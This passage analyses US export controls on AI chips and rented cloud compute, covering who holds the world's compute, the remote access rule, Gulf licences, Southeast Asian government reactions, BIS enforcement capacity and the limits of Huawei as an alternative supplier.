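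Cloud market shares measure spending, so they do not establish who owns AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 per cent of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That spending includes storage, databases and ordinary processors but excludes chips that companies use for their own products. Google's share of cloud spending was only 13 per cent in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), about half its share of AI compute. Meta is one of the largest owners of AI chips but has no market share because it has no cloud business. The European Commission's figure of more than 70 per cent for three hyperscalers in Europe has the same limitation.

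### The world's compute by type of authority

If 72 per cent of the compute is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China, about 18 per cent is in other countries. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 18 per cent would be about 4 million. The disputes over data centres in Southeast Asia, Europe and the Gulf all concern this 18 per cent.

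American companies operate about half, by investment value, of the foreign data-centre projects that Richardson and colleagues catalogued. If chips are split the same way, American providers abroad have about 9 per cent of the world's compute and foreign providers another 9 per cent. The real split could be quite different, because a project's cost is a poor guide to how many chips it contains. The table uses these estimates and shows what the United States can currently require.

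| Who runs the chips | Rough share | Identify customers | Observe workloads | Suspend service | How the US might learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers in the US | 72%, together with the next row | No general duty | No general duty | Yes, with a legal basis such as sanctions | Subpoenas, whistleblowers |
| Developers with their own data centres in the US | See above | No outside customers | No general duty | By an order to the developer | The developer or its staff |
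| US providers abroad | 9% | Yes, under the remote access rule | Only as a licence condition | Yes, through the parent company | Reports on exempt chips, company records |
| Foreign providers with chips under US export controls | 9% | Yes, under the same rule | Only as a licence condition | Indirectly, by withholding chips | Suppliers' records, location checks, visits, journalists |
| Chinese clouds with Chinese, licensed or smuggled chips | 10% | Only for chips sold under the January 2026 rule | No | No | Intelligence, customs data, prosecutions |

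Chinese companies may also be renting chips inside the United States, which requires no export licence, but there is little public evidence of this. Noah Tan thinks they mostly prefer data centres in other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on US soil (*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows how much American compute Chinese customers rent. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies without a cloud business left about 16 million. Removing what American frontier labs use left about 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers left about 9 million available for rent.

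That is her upper limit. Her lower limit, based on press reports of actual rentals, is 670,000, a figure the IAPS report also cites. She considers it much closer to the truth. The highest figure is more than 13 times the lowest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a know-your-customer scheme to find out the true figure, even if it never blocks anyone.

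American providers operating abroad can have very large Chinese customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is Oracle's biggest customer, and that their largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. That would be hundreds of times the remote access threshold. The United States can order Oracle to stop serving ByteDance, and Oracle has strong reasons to obey, so the rule's effect on this cluster depends on whether BIS grants a licence.

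**Foreign providers** are harder to command but need a steady supply of new chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If deliveries keep tripling each year, the latest year's deliveries will make up about two-thirds of all compute delivered so far. An operator cut off for one year would then have about a third of the compute it had planned for. The threat of a cutoff would matter much less if chip production levelled off, because an operator could stay competitive with its old machines.

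**Chinese cloud providers** are mostly beyond US authority. The United States can refuse to sell them more chips, but it cannot inspect or switch off those they already have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling is discovered. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000.

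### Advantages for American operators and the Gulf licences

The remote access rule exempts American companies from its country licences, which spares them a potentially expensive wait. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its value. If the cost is proportional to the length of the delay, a three-month wait for a licence would cost about $125 million.

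A bank in Kuala Lumpur that needs GPUs next spring has a reason to choose AWS over a Singaporean company. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier market.

Over several years this should shift compute from foreign providers to American providers operating abroad. The American companies were already expanding. Noah Tan counts more than $21 billion of hyperscaler investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

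Since 2023 the United States has required companies, including American ones, to get a licence before sending advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had obtained licences for its Emirati data centres after agreeing to strict safeguards. The same month, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

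US law generally keeps export licences confidential, so outsiders know their conditions only from announcements. Some conditions cover more than the security of the chips. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres there, and the Emirates promised to invest in data centres in the United States.

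In Malaysia, the United States relies on the operator's nationality, while in the Gulf it examines each sale and can write new duties into the licence. The Gulf method could give it more information, for example through regular reports on customers, but officials must spend time on every shipment. The method also depends on the buyer wanting the chips enough to accept the terms. The Emirates are well placed to attract chips, since they and the United States top the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of countries for data centres.

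### Reactions in Southeast Asia

None of the Southeast Asian governments has told its companies to defy the remote access rule. Singapore said within hours that it was studying the details and talking to American officials about "trusted access for Singapore companies", as Garekar reports. It also said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. But Singapore's home ministry has complained that US investigators gave it little help with its own inquiries into chip sales, despite repeated requests.

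Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for shipping American goods on to China and would examine data centres more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking the industry about the effect on investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without GPUs.

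Malaysia has the most to lose from the US AI chip rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, and was investigating alleged re-exports of chips (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

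Malaysia was considering its own law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips even before the rule appeared, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). That law would matter more to American enforcement than any statement of support, because Malaysian inspectors, unlike American ones, can enter the buildings. Malaysia would also decide what to look for and what to share.

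On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The rule works in nearly the opposite way, putting the heavier burden on non-American companies. Malaysia cannot make BIS approve a chip shipment to a Singaporean or Chinese-owned operator, but it can decline to help investigate one.

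Private investors may react faster than governments. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that investors and lenders were reassessing risks in Johor and across the sector, especially for projects that depend on Chinese demand. Chinese customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years, according to Noah Tan, so an operator may have borrowed against a contract that it now needs an American licence to fulfil.

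### BIS's capacity to enforce the rule

BIS is small for a task of this size. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026 to control exports of chips, machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. As recently as 2024, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Noah Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as evidence that physical exports alone already strained BIS's resources.

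There are few enough large data centres to make inspections feasible. BIS carried out about 1,500 checks on foreign users of American goods in the 2023 fiscal year. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects once a year would equal about 8 per cent of that number. The visits would need the host government's consent, and counting servers would not show who was logged in to them.

BIS often has to learn of a breach from somebody else. In one case, The New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Tan Ai Leng (2026) reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that by 24 November Malaysia was preparing to warn data centre operators about companies on US blacklists.

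Trade statistics can also reveal a problem without identifying who caused it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Newspapers and customs data won't reliably reveal an operator that exceeds the rental threshold, because renting compute doesn't move goods across a border.

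When BIS does find a violation, the penalties can be large. The maximum civil penalty is twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher, and deliberate violations can bring prison sentences. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, more than BIS's whole budget for 2026, for selling drives worth about $1.1 billion to Huawei without licences. In 2025 the software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department over sales to a Chinese military university.

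Both companies have large operations in California, where American courts can enforce judgments against them. A foreign cloud company without American assets has more to fear from losing its American suppliers than from American courts. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from buying American goods. ZTE had no other source for the parts it needed and stopped its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to get its supplies back.

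The remote access rule extends this kind of threat to whole countries. Besides import restrictions and new licence requirements, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it may downgrade the status of a country that tolerates evasion, and put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. Doing this to Malaysia would also hurt the United States, because American chip companies have factories there and the hyperscalers are building data centres there. The threat is more believable against an individual operator, such as a neocloud that has ignored warnings. The threat to countries may still have helped persuade governments to cooperate.

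### Movement to other suppliers

So far there is little sign that American companies are losing their share of the world's compute. The five largest American owners increased their share by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the United States repeatedly tightened and rewrote its controls. The remote access rule is only a few weeks old, and data-centre contracts last for years, so its effect will not appear in these figures for some time.

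Some customers had already gone to providers that were neither American nor Chinese. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to Noah Tan. Those chips exceed the rule's threshold more than 40 times over, so the Japanese company may now need a licence to serve a customer it signed up lawfully. American chip controls still apply to the deal, although an order to AWS or Microsoft would not affect it.

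The same is true of most European and national projects, as long as they keep buying from Nvidia. Deloitte predicts that countries will commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI compute in 2026, and that companies outside the United States and China will probably double their share of the world's AI compute from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030.

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, but the government withdrew the statement within about a day. The US Commerce Department had warned the same month that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. The episode shows that there was some interest in Chinese chips, and that American pressure could deter a government from pursuing it publicly.

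Those who think the controls work point to the shortage of alternatives. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to Chinese AI companies in 2026, reports that shortages of compute are holding them back. A Chinese developer refused by a cloud provider in Johor cannot easily rent the same capacity at home, and an operator in Johor can hardly replace Nvidia with a supplier that cannot meet demand in China.

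Opponents argue that each new control makes the alternatives more attractive. Beijing has pushed its technology companies to use domestic chips and responded coolly to the offer of H200s. Noah Tan argues that the United States can use cloud controls only once, so using them early gives up leverage that might be more useful in a crisis. Cloud controls might also provoke retaliation, as when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed companies. And when a Chinese developer leaves an American-run cloud, US intelligence agencies can no longer see its workloads there.

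The evidence favours the first view for the next few years. China had strong reasons to build its own chips well before November 2026, so the remote access rule probably adds little to its motivation, but it takes away compute that Chinese companies use now. The argument about lost intelligence is harder to judge, because the value of what the agencies see is secret.

Huawei's main constraint is the supply of parts and equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips. The governments of these three countries therefore partly determine how long the United States can use chip supplies to influence a cloud company in Malaysia, and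 they have their own companies' sales to consider.
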